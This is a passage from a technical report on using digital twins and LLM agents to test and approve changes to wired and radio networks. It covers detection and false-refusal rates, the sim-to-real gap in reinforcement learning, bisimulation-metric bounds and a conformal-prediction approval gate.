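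Once somebody has written the new configuration, the execution agent tests it on a copy of the network. It uses Batfish to compare the paths before and after the change, and a traffic simulator or a neural network to estimate delays. If a test fails, the engineer revises the configuration and tries again. If all the tests pass, a person reads the report and decides whether to deploy the change. If the same area of the live network has changed in the meantime, the new configuration needs new tests.

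Conventional software does the network calculations in this design, so a language model's poor arithmetic does less harm than it did with the laboratory heaters. The weak point is the choice of tests, because a fault that no test covers will go undetected. The tools also limit what a test can find. The researchers had to extend Batfish to handle routing features that it lacked. The paper's abstract includes emulation in the twin, but the researchers have only planned that part, so Aether as built would probably miss an undocumented quirk like the one at ByteDance.

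### What Aether's detection rate hides

Auge and colleagues report that Aether detected 100% of errors, covered 92% to 96% of the checks that experts wanted and took 6 to 7 minutes. These figures come from replaying two past incidents on a 25-router laboratory copy of the provider's network. The researchers separately tested eight synthetic changes, each in a correct and a faulty version. Aether is a system for wired routers, and its evaluation involved no radio network.

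| | Eight synthetic changes | Routing-loop incident | Summary-route incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes blocked | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocked changes that were faulty | 64% | 57% | 90% |
| Experts' checks covered, average per run | not reported | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Average time | 223 s | 414 s | 395 s |

Network experts used the provider's incident reviews to define the correct results for the two incidents. One expert prepared the cases for the synthetic changes with help from generative AI. A language model then scored the individual agents' answers against the expert's. The figures for blocked changes don't depend on these scores, because the researchers knew in advance which versions were faulty.

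The second row of the table matters as much as the first. A gate that blocked every change would also catch 100% of the errors, and if half the changes were faulty, 50% of its refusals would be correct. Aether's 57% on the routing loop is not much better. With equal numbers of correct and faulty versions, the share of correct changes that the system blocks is

$$F = D\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

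where $D$ is the share of faulty changes blocked and $P$ the share of blocked changes that were faulty. The result is about 53% for the synthetic changes, 75% for the routing loop and 11% for the summary route. In practice, most changes are correct. If 5 in every 100 were faulty, the synthetic rates would mean blocking all or nearly all of those 5, along with about 50 good ones.

Many of these false refusals came from tests that failed because the query agent wrote a faulty database query or misread the answer, or because the twin didn't hold the data the test needed. Tests that used a dedicated tool were more reliable. If only the test aimed at the main fault is counted, 89% of the refusals in the synthetic cases were correct, as were all of those in the two incidents. But an engineer with a new change doesn't know which fault is the main one and has to read all the failures. All five agents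 ran on GPT-4o, so a current model might well make fewer query errors.

Aether also left out some important tests. In 25% of the runs on the routing loop, it omitted the end-to-end connectivity test, and in 11% of the runs on the summary route, it omitted the test that the individual routes had disappeared. Other tests caught the fault each time. Aether's worst result was on a synthetic case in which maintenance on a router would shift traffic to a backup path with a hidden fault. It blocked the faulty version only 60% of the time.

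### Trying out radio control applications

A radio network configuration can be free of errors and still give poor service, because service depends on signal quality and on how many people are using a cell. The twin therefore has to estimate service under changing demand. The applications to test are often rApps, which *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes as running policy-driven control loops on O-RAN's non-real-time controller.

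*From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (Aroua, Aravanis and colleagues, 2026) proposes E-ARC, which uses a twin to choose settings for energy-saving rApps. An operator might ask to cut energy use by more than 15% while still meeting at least 95% of throughput demand. A language-model agent interprets the request and picks a suitable rApp. A twin agent then tries different settings before anything reaches the network, and a deployment agent installs the chosen configuration and monitors it.

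The twin tests settings in two stages. First, a lightweight simulator replays recorded traffic and can try many settings in seconds or minutes. The twin then tests the few promising ones in a full software copy of the radio network and its controllers, which takes a few minutes per scenario. This is fast enough for an rApp whose settings last for hours.

One rApp switches off some of a base station's carriers, the frequency bands on which it transmits, when few people are using them. The researchers evaluated it on a month of recorded traffic from a site with five carriers, one of which always stayed on. When the rApp was set to switch carriers off at 20% load and back on at 30%, it saved 19.6% of the energy and met the throughput target 95.8% of the time, just above the required 95%.

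Another rApp accounts for the experience of users running AI applications at the edge of the network. It cut energy use by about 15% and met its service target in 96.5% of the 15-minute intervals. It missed the target about three times a day on average, although it is designed to apply only settings that preserve service for all users.

The researchers also tested whether the language model could turn 50 operator requests into the right sequence of steps, including the call to the twin. Cloud models such as GPT-4.1 succeeded with 85% to 95% of the requests, and local models with about 8 billion parameters succeeded with 40% to 55%. Some of these errors could affect safety, because a language model that controls whether the twin is called might skip the test. It would be safer for the deployment software to reject any configuration without a test result from the twin.

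The evidence for E-ARC consists of rApps run on recorded traffic, a test of how well language models route requests, and typical running times for the twin. Aroua and colleagues don't report how closely either stage of the twin matched a live network, or how many settings the twin rejected. They also describe a loop in which live measurements make the twin more accurate over time, but give no results for it.

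### Checking the data behind an action

A test in a twin starts from measurements, and some of them may be out of date by the time the action takes effect. For instance, the data rate $r$ that a phone can get depends on its bandwidth $W$ and the ratio $\gamma$ of signal to interference and noise:

$$r = W \log_2(1 + \gamma)$$

With 10 MHz of bandwidth and a ratio of 15, the phone can get 40 megabits per second, so a plan to provide 30 is feasible. If the user walks behind a building and the ratio falls to 3, the same bandwidth provides only 20, so the action is no longer justified even though the original calculation was correct.

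*WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for this kind of problem. It mainly checks whether current data supports an action. It has no digital twin, and it predicts an action's effects only with formulas like the one above. For the data check, each important value must have a recognised name, a valid unit and a known source, be recent enough, and agree with other measurements of the same quantity. The system treats a calculated value as being as old as its oldest input, so a new calculation from a stale reading doesn't count as recent.

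When a value fails a check, the system tries to repair it, for example by converting a unit or using a second up-to-date source, and then repeats the checks. If everything passes, it applies the action. Otherwise it waits for newer data, queries an unavailable source again, or refers the case to a person when trusted sources disagree.

The researchers tested it with 600 cases per language model, covering wireless calculations, the division of network capacity and handovers between base stations. They introduced faults into the data, so that applying the action was right in 200 cases and wrong in 400. The table shows the share of all 600 cases in which each method applied an action that a condition should have blocked.

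| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers in one pass | 49.0% | 47.5% | 88.7% |
| Existing wireless agent with the written rules | 49.0% | 36.3% | 82.2% |
| Model checks its answer with tools | 18.7% | 30.0% | 88.5% |
| WirelessOpsAgent | 7.8% | 17.2% | 10.3% |

WirelessOpsAgent achieved this improvement while still acting in many of the cases where it should. Of the 200 cases where applying the action was right, it produced a complete and safe action in 72.5%, 48.0% and 66.0% with the three models, compared with at most 25.5% for any other method. It never applied an action in the 400 cases where it should have held back. The remaining unsafe actions all came from cases where acting was right in principle but the scorer found a violation.

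Most of those violations were scoring mistakes, at least for GPT-5.4-mini. Lu and colleagues audited the results and found that the scorer had treated harmless differences between measurements as serious conflicts, and so had marked 39 correct decisions as unsafe. Without that group of cases, 8 of 480 actions (1.7%) were unsafe, compared with 89 for the method in which the model checks its own answer with tools. The same scorer graded the other two models, so their figures may well be too high.

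The comparison also favours WirelessOpsAgent because its code contains nearly the same ordered rules that determine the benchmark's correct answers. The rules call for referring conflicts to a person, retrying unavailable sources and waiting when data is stale. The other methods used a language model to apply a written explanation of the possible actions. The result is good evidence that ordinary software follows such rules more reliably than a language model does, but weaker evidence that these rules would catch the data faults of a live network, which the researchers did not test.

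When the researchers removed the system's checks for old and conflicting data, unsafe actions with GPT-5.4-mini rose from 7.8% to 35.5%. The same checks could run before a twin copies the state of a network, so that the simulation doesn't start from an old reading. But they rely on correct labels, so an old measurement would pass the age check if a faulty sensor gave it a new time stamp.

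## Training agents in a twin and measuring whether the twin is good enough

An agent can also learn which actions to propose by practising in a twin, since trial and error on a live radio network would disrupt customers' service. Tao and colleagues warn that an agent exploring freely on live equipment could also breach service contracts and even make the network unstable. For example, the agent that divides a base station's capacity among a surveillance camera, a laptop and a smartphone has 36 ways to do so if it works in steps of 10% and gives each device at least 10%. Trying each of them ten times in 100 different traffic situations takes 36,000 decisions, many of which will leave one device with too little. Many real controllers adjust hundreds of settings at once and have far more combinations to try.

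Restricting the agent to quiet hours would make its mistakes less harmful, but the agent would learn nothing about busy hours, which a twin can simulate.

### When the twin's traffic is too regular

An agent trained on steady traffic can do badly on the real network. Suppose the real camera sends 3 megabits per second most of the time and 23 for one second in every ten, when something moves in front of it. Its average is 5. If the twin's camera sends a steady 5 megabits per second, an agent trained there learns that a share of 6 megabits per second is plenty, because the video never runs late. On the real network, each burst leaves 17 megabits waiting. The spare capacity between bursts is 3 megabits per second, so the backlog takes almost 6 seconds to clear, and the video runs late about two-thirds of the time.

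*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) measured a similar effect in link adaptation, the task of choosing how much data to pack into each radio transmission. It compared two policies with the same neural-network design, trained on the same number of simulated networks. One was trained only on networks with constant demand, where every device always had data waiting, and the other on randomly varied networks. The policy trained on varied networks did about four times as well with mobile broadband traffic and about twice as well with mixed traffic. Under constant demand, the two performed equally well, so a test limited to that condition would not have shown the difference.

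A policy can also work under one kind of change and fail under another. In *Towards Joint Learning of Optimal MAC Signaling and Wireless Channel Access* (2020), devices learned to take turns on a shared radio channel. Their policies still worked with new error rates and new numbers of devices, but were overfitted to the number of packets the devices had to send in training.

The same problem arises when the network only carries an agent's commands. *CALF* (2026) tested agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. Agents trained without network delays or lost packets scored about 80% lower over poor Wi-Fi than in the clean simulation. Training with a model of the network cut the drop to 21%. *CALF* found that the model had to include both random variation in delay and lost packets.

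*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews two broad remedies for the gap between a twin and the real network. Engineers can calibrate the twin with measurements from the real network, or they can train in a way that allows for the remaining gap. One such training method uses a range of plausible twins instead of a single one. Another uses a small set of real measurements to correct the training error computed from simulated data.

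Engineers can also add rare events to the twin. *EdgeAgentX-DT* (Ray, 2025) proposes using generative models to invent traffic surges, failed devices and jamming for a military network, and reports 10–15% higher throughput under heavy jamming. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so the result doesn't show that the invented surges resemble real ones.

### Fidelity for a particular task

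Calibration needs a measure of how much the twin differs from the network. The usual practice is to check each part of the twin separately, such as signal strength, users' movements and traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing whole distributions instead of averages, including bursts of lost packets and the gap in the 95th percentile of delay. This would have revealed the missing bursts in the camera example.

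Checking a twin's parts separately still doesn't show which errors matter. Tao and colleagues imagine two twins with the same average accuracy. One has an excellent radio model and a poor model of users' movements, while the other has two moderate models. One may train a much better agent than the other, but the average can't show which. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) points to the cause: small errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions, and a policy can come to depend on behaviour that exists only in the simulator.

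Tao and colleagues therefore propose *task-centric fidelity*, which is how closely the twin's behaviour matches the network's from the point of view of an agent with a given task. By this standard, a more detailed twin isn't always better. An engineer might have radio maps with resolutions of 0.1, 1 and 10 metres. If the mismatch is nearly the same at 0.1 and 1 metre, the 1-metre map is good enough for that task, though perhaps not for another. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly judges simulators in general by how well the policies trained in them perform in the real world.

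The direct way to apply this standard is to run a policy in both the twin and the physical system. *TwinRL* (2026) did so with a robot that inserts a hexagonal block, dividing the workspace into a grid and comparing the real and simulated success rates. The twin reproduced the overall pattern of easy and difficult positions. This test suits a task where failure does little harm, but a failed policy on a live network interrupts service, so network engineers would prefer a measure they can compute before deployment.

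### Values and losses

Such a measure can build on the Markov decision process, which has states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $R(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(\tilde{s} \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past, such as the length of the camera's queue.

To judge a policy over time, the mathematics adds up its rewards but gives later ones less weight. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The value of policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is its expected discounted total:

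$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{\tilde{s}} P(\tilde{s} \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(\tilde{s})$$

The best possible value is $V^{*}(s)$, and a policy's loss, or regret, is $V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$. In the twin, $R'$ and $P'$ replace $R$ and $P$. Training makes the loss in the twin small, but the operator cares about the loss on the network.

### The bisimulation metric

In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced the bisimulation metric, which measures how similar two states of a single Markov decision process are. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, extended it to compare a state $s$ of the real network with a state $s'$ of the twin. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to next states that are themselves close:

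$$d(s,s') = \max_{a} \Big\{ \big|R(s,a) - R'(s',a)\big| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P'(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. The effort of moving probability from one state to another is the amount moved times the distance between the states. Suppose giving the camera 20% of the capacity leads to congestion 30% of the time on the network but 20% of the time in the twin. Matching the two means moving 0.1 of probability between "congested" and "clear". If those states are 5 apart, the move adds 0.5 to $W_1$, on top of anything added by the probability that stays in place.

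The metric uses the maximum error across actions, so it doesn't depend on any policy and an engineer can compute it before training starts. However, one badly modelled action determines the score, even if no sensible agent would take it.

Because $d$ appears on both sides of the definition, software finds it by repetition. It starts with a distance of zero everywhere, computes the right-hand side, feeds the result back in and continues until the numbers settle. Tao and colleagues note that $d$ is not strictly a metric, because the same state can lie at a distance greater than zero from its own copy in the twin. That distance is the quantity of interest. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any state and its copy, and let $L_{\text{real}}$ and $L_{\text{twin}}$ be a policy's largest losses over all starting states. The theorem is then

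$$L_{\text{real}} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, D + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_{\text{twin}}$$

The proof splits the real loss into three gaps. The best real value and the best value in the twin differ by at most $D$. The gap between the best value in the twin and the policy's value there is at most $L_{\text{twin}}$. The policy's own values in the two environments differ by at most $D + \gamma L_{\text{real}} + \gamma L_{\text{twin}}$, because the metric limits the error of one step and the two losses limit what follows. Adding the gaps gives

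$$L_{\text{real}} \le 2D + (1+\gamma)\,L_{\text{twin}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{real}}$$

and moving the last term to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the theorem.

$L_{\text{twin}}$ reflects the quality of the training, and $D$ reflects the quality of the twin. Training for longer can reduce $L_{\text{twin}}$ but not $D$.

### A bound of 20 on a loss of zero

The smallest possible example shows how loose the bound can be. Imagine a network with a single state and two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The real rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. The twin puts both of them 0.1 too high, at 0.6 and 0.9. With only one state, the Wasserstein distance is $d$ itself, so

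$$d = 0.1 + 0.9\,d, \qquad d = 1$$

If training finds the best policy in the twin, then $L_{\text{twin}} = 0$ and the bound on the real loss is $2/(1-0.9) \times 1 = 20$. But the largest possible total reward is 10, so no policy could lose more than 10. The true loss is zero, because an equal error on both actions doesn't change which one is better, so the agent still learns the right one.

Errors of the same size can hurt the agent's performance if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the real rewards are 0.5 and 0.69, but the twin overestimates the first by 0.1 and underestimates the second by 0.1, giving 0.6 and 0.59. The agent now learns the worse action and loses 0.19 at every step, or 1.9 in total. The metric is still 1 and the bound is still 20, because the metric measures the size of the twin's errors but not whether they change the agent's decision.

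With perfect training and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only if $D$ is less than 0.5. In the one-state network, this requires a reward error below 0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and below 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives more weight to future rewards.

The bound is loose, but it held in tests. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, generated random processes with 20 states and 5 actions, small enough to compute every loss exactly. In 100 trials at each of nine values of the discount factor $\gamma$, the loss never exceeded the bound, whereas an earlier measure by Song and colleagues did not bound it. Tao, Xu and You acknowledge that operators usually care about the long-run average reward, which corresponds to $\gamma$ approaching 1, and that the bound becomes infinite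 in that limit.

The paper that introduced the twin version tested it with an agent that decides which service requests a 5G network accepts. The "real" network was itself a simulation. Over hundreds of runs, the worst loss rose roughly linearly with the twin's error, as the theorem suggests. The paper treated the slope of the line as an unspecified constant, so the runs support the shape of the bound but not the size of its multipliers.

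### How much data the metric needs

Computing the metric exactly takes on the order of $|A||S|^4 \log|S|$ operations per repetition, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Tao and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper version based on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the congestion example it is 0.1. The cheaper version treats every misplaced bit of probability as if it had moved the greatest possible distance:

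$$d_{\text{TV}}(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ \big|R(s,a) - R'(s',a)\big| + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \text{TV}(P, P') \Big\}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest difference between any real reward and any reward in the twin for the same action. The first term of the bound on the real loss becomes $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest $d_{\text{TV}}$. Computing this takes only about $|A||S|^2$ operations but loosens the bound further. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and perfectly accurate rewards, the bound is 1,800 times the total variation distance. For the bound to fall below 10, the total variation distance between the twin's probabilities and the real ones would have to be less than about half a percentage point for every action in every state.

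Engineers don't know the real probabilities and have to estimate them by counting. For $K$ samples of each action in each state, from both the twin and the network, Tao and colleagues give the formula

$$K \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}\right) \frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S|^2}{2\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error in $d_{\text{TV}}$ and $1-\alpha$ the confidence. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is

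$$K \ge 3.69 \times \frac{0.81 \times 10{,}000}{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.01} \approx 150 \text{ million}$$

for each combination of state and action. Even this much data doesn't give a useful bound, because the tolerance of 0.1 alone adds $200 \times 0.1 = 20$ to it. For the sampling error to add only 1, the tolerance has to be 0.005, which requires 400 times as many samples.

The proof also omits a step. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a frequency in a sample is far from the true probability, to one next state at a time. But the proof holds only if the estimates for all 100 next states are accurate at once, in both environments and for every action. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being too far off, the chance of at least one such error can be much higher. The standard fix is a union bound, which divides the permitted 5% among all the estimates. With 5 actions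 there are 100,000 estimates, and the fix raises $K$ by a factor of about four.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality differently gives a much smaller number. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over any set of next states, so one can apply the inequality to each set instead of each state. There are $2^{100}$ sets, but the chance of a large error falls exponentially with $K$, so a relatively small $K$ is enough to cover them all. The table compares the three calculations for 100 states and 5 actions.

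| Calculation | Samples per state and action, tolerance 0.1 | Samples per state and action, tolerance 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 150 million | 60 billion |
| Published argument with the union bound added | 620 million | 250 billion |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied to sets of next states | 1.3 million | 510 million |

So the published number of samples is more than enough in this example, although the published proof doesn't show this. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a later paper on the generalised metric, still treats the next states one at a time. It also gives a formula for the number of samples needed to build a twin and train a near-optimal policy in it. For a loss below 1 in the same example, the formula gives about 15 billion samples per state and action.

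With too little data, even a perfect twin appears inaccurate. Suppose the twin is identical to the network, each action leads to 100 equally likely next states, and an engineer takes 1,000 samples from each environment. Random differences between the samples would produce an apparent total variation distance of about 0.18 and a bound of more than 300. *MICo* (2021) lists this kind of bias, along with the amount of computation required, among the known weaknesses of estimating bisimulation metrics from samples.

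Grouping similar states reduces the number of samples needed but adds further error. Grouping is essential for a language-model agent, whose state is a prompt, because two differently worded prompts can describe the same network. Tao and colleagues suggest having the language model condense each prompt into a short list of numbers, from which software then computes the metric. This could hide a dangerous difference if the model gave nearly the same numbers to two situations that call for different actions.

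### One hundred twins of one base station

Although the bound is loose, the metric may still rank twins well. Tao and colleagues tested this on their base station with its camera, laptop and smartphone. They recorded 36 hours of operation and used the data to build 100 candidate twins, which differed in neural network size and training time. They computed the metric for each twin, trained an agent in each and ran all 100 agents on the testbed.

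Twins with a low metric consistently produced agents whose worst performance was better. Some twins with a high metric also produced good agents, which is compatible with the theorem because a high upper limit on the loss still allows a small loss. For comparison, the researchers scored each twin by how well it predicted the devices' traffic one step ahead. This score ranked the twins less accurately, and several twins that predicted well produced poor agents. Small errors at each step can add up to a large error over many steps, which a one-step score doesn't measure.

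Engineers can use the ranking to discard most twins before training. The researchers kept the 5% of twins that scored best on the metric, and the best policy trained in them performed about as well as the best policy from all 100 twins. This cut training by 95% and testing by more than 97%.

The 95% saving comes from training 5 agents instead of 100, so choosing five at random would have saved as much. A better test of the metric is how much performance is lost by running the tested policies on the network instead of the best one. Five average policies would have accounted for 5% of the loss from testing all 100, but the selected five accounted for less than 3%, so on average they lost less than three-fifths as much as a typical policy. The metric also did better than random selection and selection by one-step prediction or by the reward the agent earned in its own twin. That reward is a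 poor guide because a twin that makes the task too easy also produces high scores.

The savings don't include the work of building the twins, and the researchers had to build all 100 before they could compute the metric. The twins were also closely related models trained on the same recordings, so the study doesn't show how well the metric would compare a neural network with a detailed physical simulation. The study used an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and didn't test the proposal for language models.

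The study supports the ranking but not the guarantee. Even at 1,000 decisions per second, 36 hours would yield only 130 million records. Spread evenly over 100 states and 5 actions, that is 260,000 records for each state-action pair. Every calculation in the table requires more.

### Actions that the data don't contain

A network's records are never spread evenly, because they come from whatever policy it already uses. Tao and colleagues say these records are enough, because rewards and transition probabilities are properties of the environment and don't depend on how actions are chosen. They conclude that engineers can collect data under an ordinary scheduler, without risky exploration.

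The premise is right, provided the recorded state includes everything that influenced the scheduler's choices. A record of what happened when the camera received 20% of capacity is valid whoever made that choice. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the records contain only the actions the scheduler took. A scheduler that shares capacity equally produces no data on giving the camera 10% and the laptop 80%. The metric takes its maximum over all actions, and the formula for $K$ requires samples of every action in every state.

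Suppose the equal split earns a real reward of 0.6 at every step and the twin reproduces it exactly. Starving the camera would earn 0.2 on the real network, but nobody has tried it, and the twin extrapolates a reward of 0.9. If software computes the metric only from the recorded action, the result and the apparent bound are both zero. The agent learns to starve the camera, since that is the best action in the twin, and loses 0.4 per step on the real network, or a discounted total of 4 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The theorem still holds, because the engineer computed a different quantity from the true metric, which is 7.

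Training makes this more likely than it would be by chance, because an agent seeks out the actions with the highest rewards, including those whose rewards are high only because of an error in the twin. Rare actions cause a milder form of the same problem. If the scheduler gives the camera 10% once in every thousand decisions, it must visit a state 1.3 billion times to collect 1.3 million samples of that action there.

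The testbed results are consistent with this. A metric estimated from 36 hours of records ranked 100 similar twins well, which is possible even if the records covered only part of the range of actions. The results don't show that the metric would detect a large error in how a twin models an action missing from the records.

An engineer can restrict the agent to actions that are well represented in the records, but this limits how far it can improve on the existing scheduler. Otherwise, somebody has to try the new actions on the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* suggests a limited amount of further training on the network, either with a safety shield that blocks dangerous actions or in shadow mode, where the agent makes decisions that the network does not carry out. Shadow mode is safe and shows how often the agent would depart from the existing policy, but it produces no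 data on what the new actions would do.

### Average reward and dangerous events

Even a tight bound computed from complete data would limit only the expected total reward. Suppose a policy's loss is at most 0.5 out of a possible 10. The bound would allow the network to lose 5% of its throughput all the time, or to work perfectly 95% of the time and fail completely for the rest. An operator may accept the first but not the second.

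Average performance and safety can change by very different amounts between a twin and reality. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, trained driving policies in a simple simulation, then ran them in a detailed twin of their laboratory and on three real model cars about 22 centimetres long. From the twin to the laboratory, average speed fell 6%, from 0.771 to 0.728 metres per second, while collisions between cars more than doubled, from 2.10 to 4.49 per 100 metres. The collision counts varied widely between the 27 runs in each environment, and a measure that ignores extreme runs rose by a smaller factor, from 1.47 to 2.45. By either measure, an engineer who checked only speed would have judged the twin accurate and had little warning of the increase in collisions.

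Tao and colleagues suggest penalising missed deadlines in the reward for services that need very reliable connections. This makes training more cautious, but it doesn't turn the bound into a safety guarantee. If the penalty for a dangerous event rises from 1 to 100, $R_{\max}$ rises about a hundredfold, and so does the part of the bound that comes from errors in the probabilities. Dividing the new bound by the new penalty gives the same limit on the number of events as before, but the published formula requires 10,000 times as many samples. Discounting also weakens the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an outage 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of its full penalty, so an action that eventually causes an outage can look harmless.

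It is better to count dangerous events separately. An engineer can define a second "reward" that is 1 when the camera's picture freezes and 0 otherwise, so that a policy's value is its expected discounted number of freezes. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* includes a version of the metric for a single fixed policy, which limits the difference between that policy's value in the twin and in reality. Applied to the second reward, this version would limit the error in the twin's count of freezes. It requires real data only on the actions the trained policy takes, not on every action in every state. But if the policy takes actions that the old scheduler never took, those data won't exist until the policy runs on the real network.

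## Allowing for the twin's error when approving an action

The bisimulation metric rates a whole twin before an agent starts work. A gate needs an estimate of how wrong a single prediction might be, because an action can stay within a safety limit in the twin and violate it on the real equipment. Ko and Lin's simulator predicted that one strategy would produce 91.6 instruments an hour on a line with a minimum of 90, and their system recommended it. If the simulator's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the real line would fall below the minimum about 36% of the time.

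A safer gate puts a range of plausible outcomes around the twin's best estimate and compares the limit with the pessimistic end of that range. That end is the lowest value when the limit is a floor, such as a minimum data rate, and the highest when it is a ceiling, such as the maximum pressure in the pump's vessel. If the limit is 9 bar and the twin predicts 8.6 bar, an error of up to 4% means the pressure could reach 8.94 bar, so the gate allows the command. With an error of up to 5%, the pressure could reach 9.03 bar, so the gate refuses it.

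### From live measurements to a prediction

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that sets the width of this range from the twin's recorded errors. The gate checks the actions of xApps, the O-RAN applications that adjust a radio network within a second.

The network regularly reports measurements such as throughput and the number of resource blocks in use. A machine-learning model infers from these reports the simulator settings that would reproduce them, including bandwidth, packet size and the handover rule. The researchers trained this model on simulated networks, whose settings they knew. Software then runs the simulator with the inferred settings and checks its output against the live measurements. As new reports arrive, a separate calibrator corrects the output further.

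Different settings can produce similar measurements, so some settings are inferred less accurately than others. Errors ranged from a few percent for the settings that affect the measurements most clearly to more than 100% for the size of the data buffers. A wrong buffer size may make no difference at the present load but matter a great deal once an action sends more traffic through the cell. Zhang and colleagues therefore point out that matching every current measurement does not show how often a twin is wrong about an action.

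One run of the simulator takes minutes, which is far too long for an xApp. A faster forward model predicts the measurements that would follow an action, without a new simulation, and the approval check takes microseconds. This model may be less accurate than the simulator, but the gate bases its margin on the fast model's own prediction errors, so the margin allows for any lost accuracy.

### The radius and the approval rule

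After each action, software compares the predicted value $\hat{y}$ with the measured value $x$ and divides the size of the error by the prediction:

$$s = \frac{|x - \hat{y}|}{\hat{y}}$$

If the twin predicted 50 megabits per second (Mbps) and the network delivered 46, the error is 8%. The gate allows for errors up to a radius $q$, which should be large enough that only a share $\alpha$ of errors exceed it. The operator sets $\alpha$, the error budget.

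The method is called conformal prediction. With 99 past errors and a budget of 10%, it sets the radius at the 90th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the past ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the radius.

OpenTwin takes its first radius from a window of past predictions and then adjusts it after every action. In the simplest form of such an adjustment,

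$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a budget of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss widens the radius by 0.9 percentage points and each prediction within the radius narrows it by 0.1. The radius therefore settles where one prediction in ten misses.

To check an action $a$, the gate forms the set of outcomes within the radius and approves the action only if the whole set lies in the operator's safe region $S$:

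$$C(a) = \{x : |x - \hat{y}(a)| \le q\,\hat{y}(a)\}, \qquad \text{approve } a \text{ if } C(a) \subseteq S$$

For a throughput floor $F$, this means approving the action only if $\hat{y}(a)(1-q) \ge F$.

If the floor is 30 Mbps and the radius is 11%, a prediction of 32 Mbps gives a range of 28.5 to 35.5 Mbps. The gate rejects the action because the low end of the range is below the floor, even though the prediction itself is above it. A prediction of 50 Mbps gives a range of 44.5 to 55.5 Mbps, so the gate approves the action. The lowest prediction that can pass is 30/0.89, or 33.7 Mbps.

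When no proposed action passes, OpenTwin applies a null action, which leaves the network as it is.

### The test on radio hardware

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on a physical radio link, with the radius fixed at 11.0% and the floor at 30 Mbps. They weakened the signal in steps, using the gate to check whether each step was acceptable. Engineers measure this weakening, or attenuation, in decibels (dB). A 30 dB step cuts the signal's power to a thousandth, and a 40 dB step cuts it to a ten-thousandth. The gate rejected two steps, and the researchers then bypassed it and ran those steps to see what would happen.

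| Attenuation | Gate's decision | Result on the radio link | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 dB | approved | floor held | correct approvals |
| 35 dB | refused | just above 30 Mbps | false refusal |
| 40 dB | refused | below 30 Mbps | correct refusal |

The gate made no false passes, but only one of the attenuation steps tested, 40 dB, was unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed the same radio conditions five times, and the measurements agreed to within a median of 0.5%, so the link behaved consistently. They don't report how many times they ran each step.

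The safety margin didn't cause the false refusal at 35 dB. The twin predicted a throughput that was too low by about the radius. If the real value was 31 Mbps, for example, the prediction was about 28, already below the 30 Mbps floor. A gate that used only the best estimate would have made the same decisions at this step and all the others. The test therefore shows that the gate can work with real radio equipment, but not that the margin improves its decisions. To show that, the researchers would need to test actions for which the twin predicts slightly more than 30 Mbps but the link delivers less than 30.

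In another session on the same hardware, which ran the full loop, the twin's estimate of the attenuation was off by 5.82 dB, almost a factor of four in signal power. The gate didn't use this estimate when it screened the possible recovery actions, and the action it approved restored throughput to about 119 Mbps.

### What calibration promises

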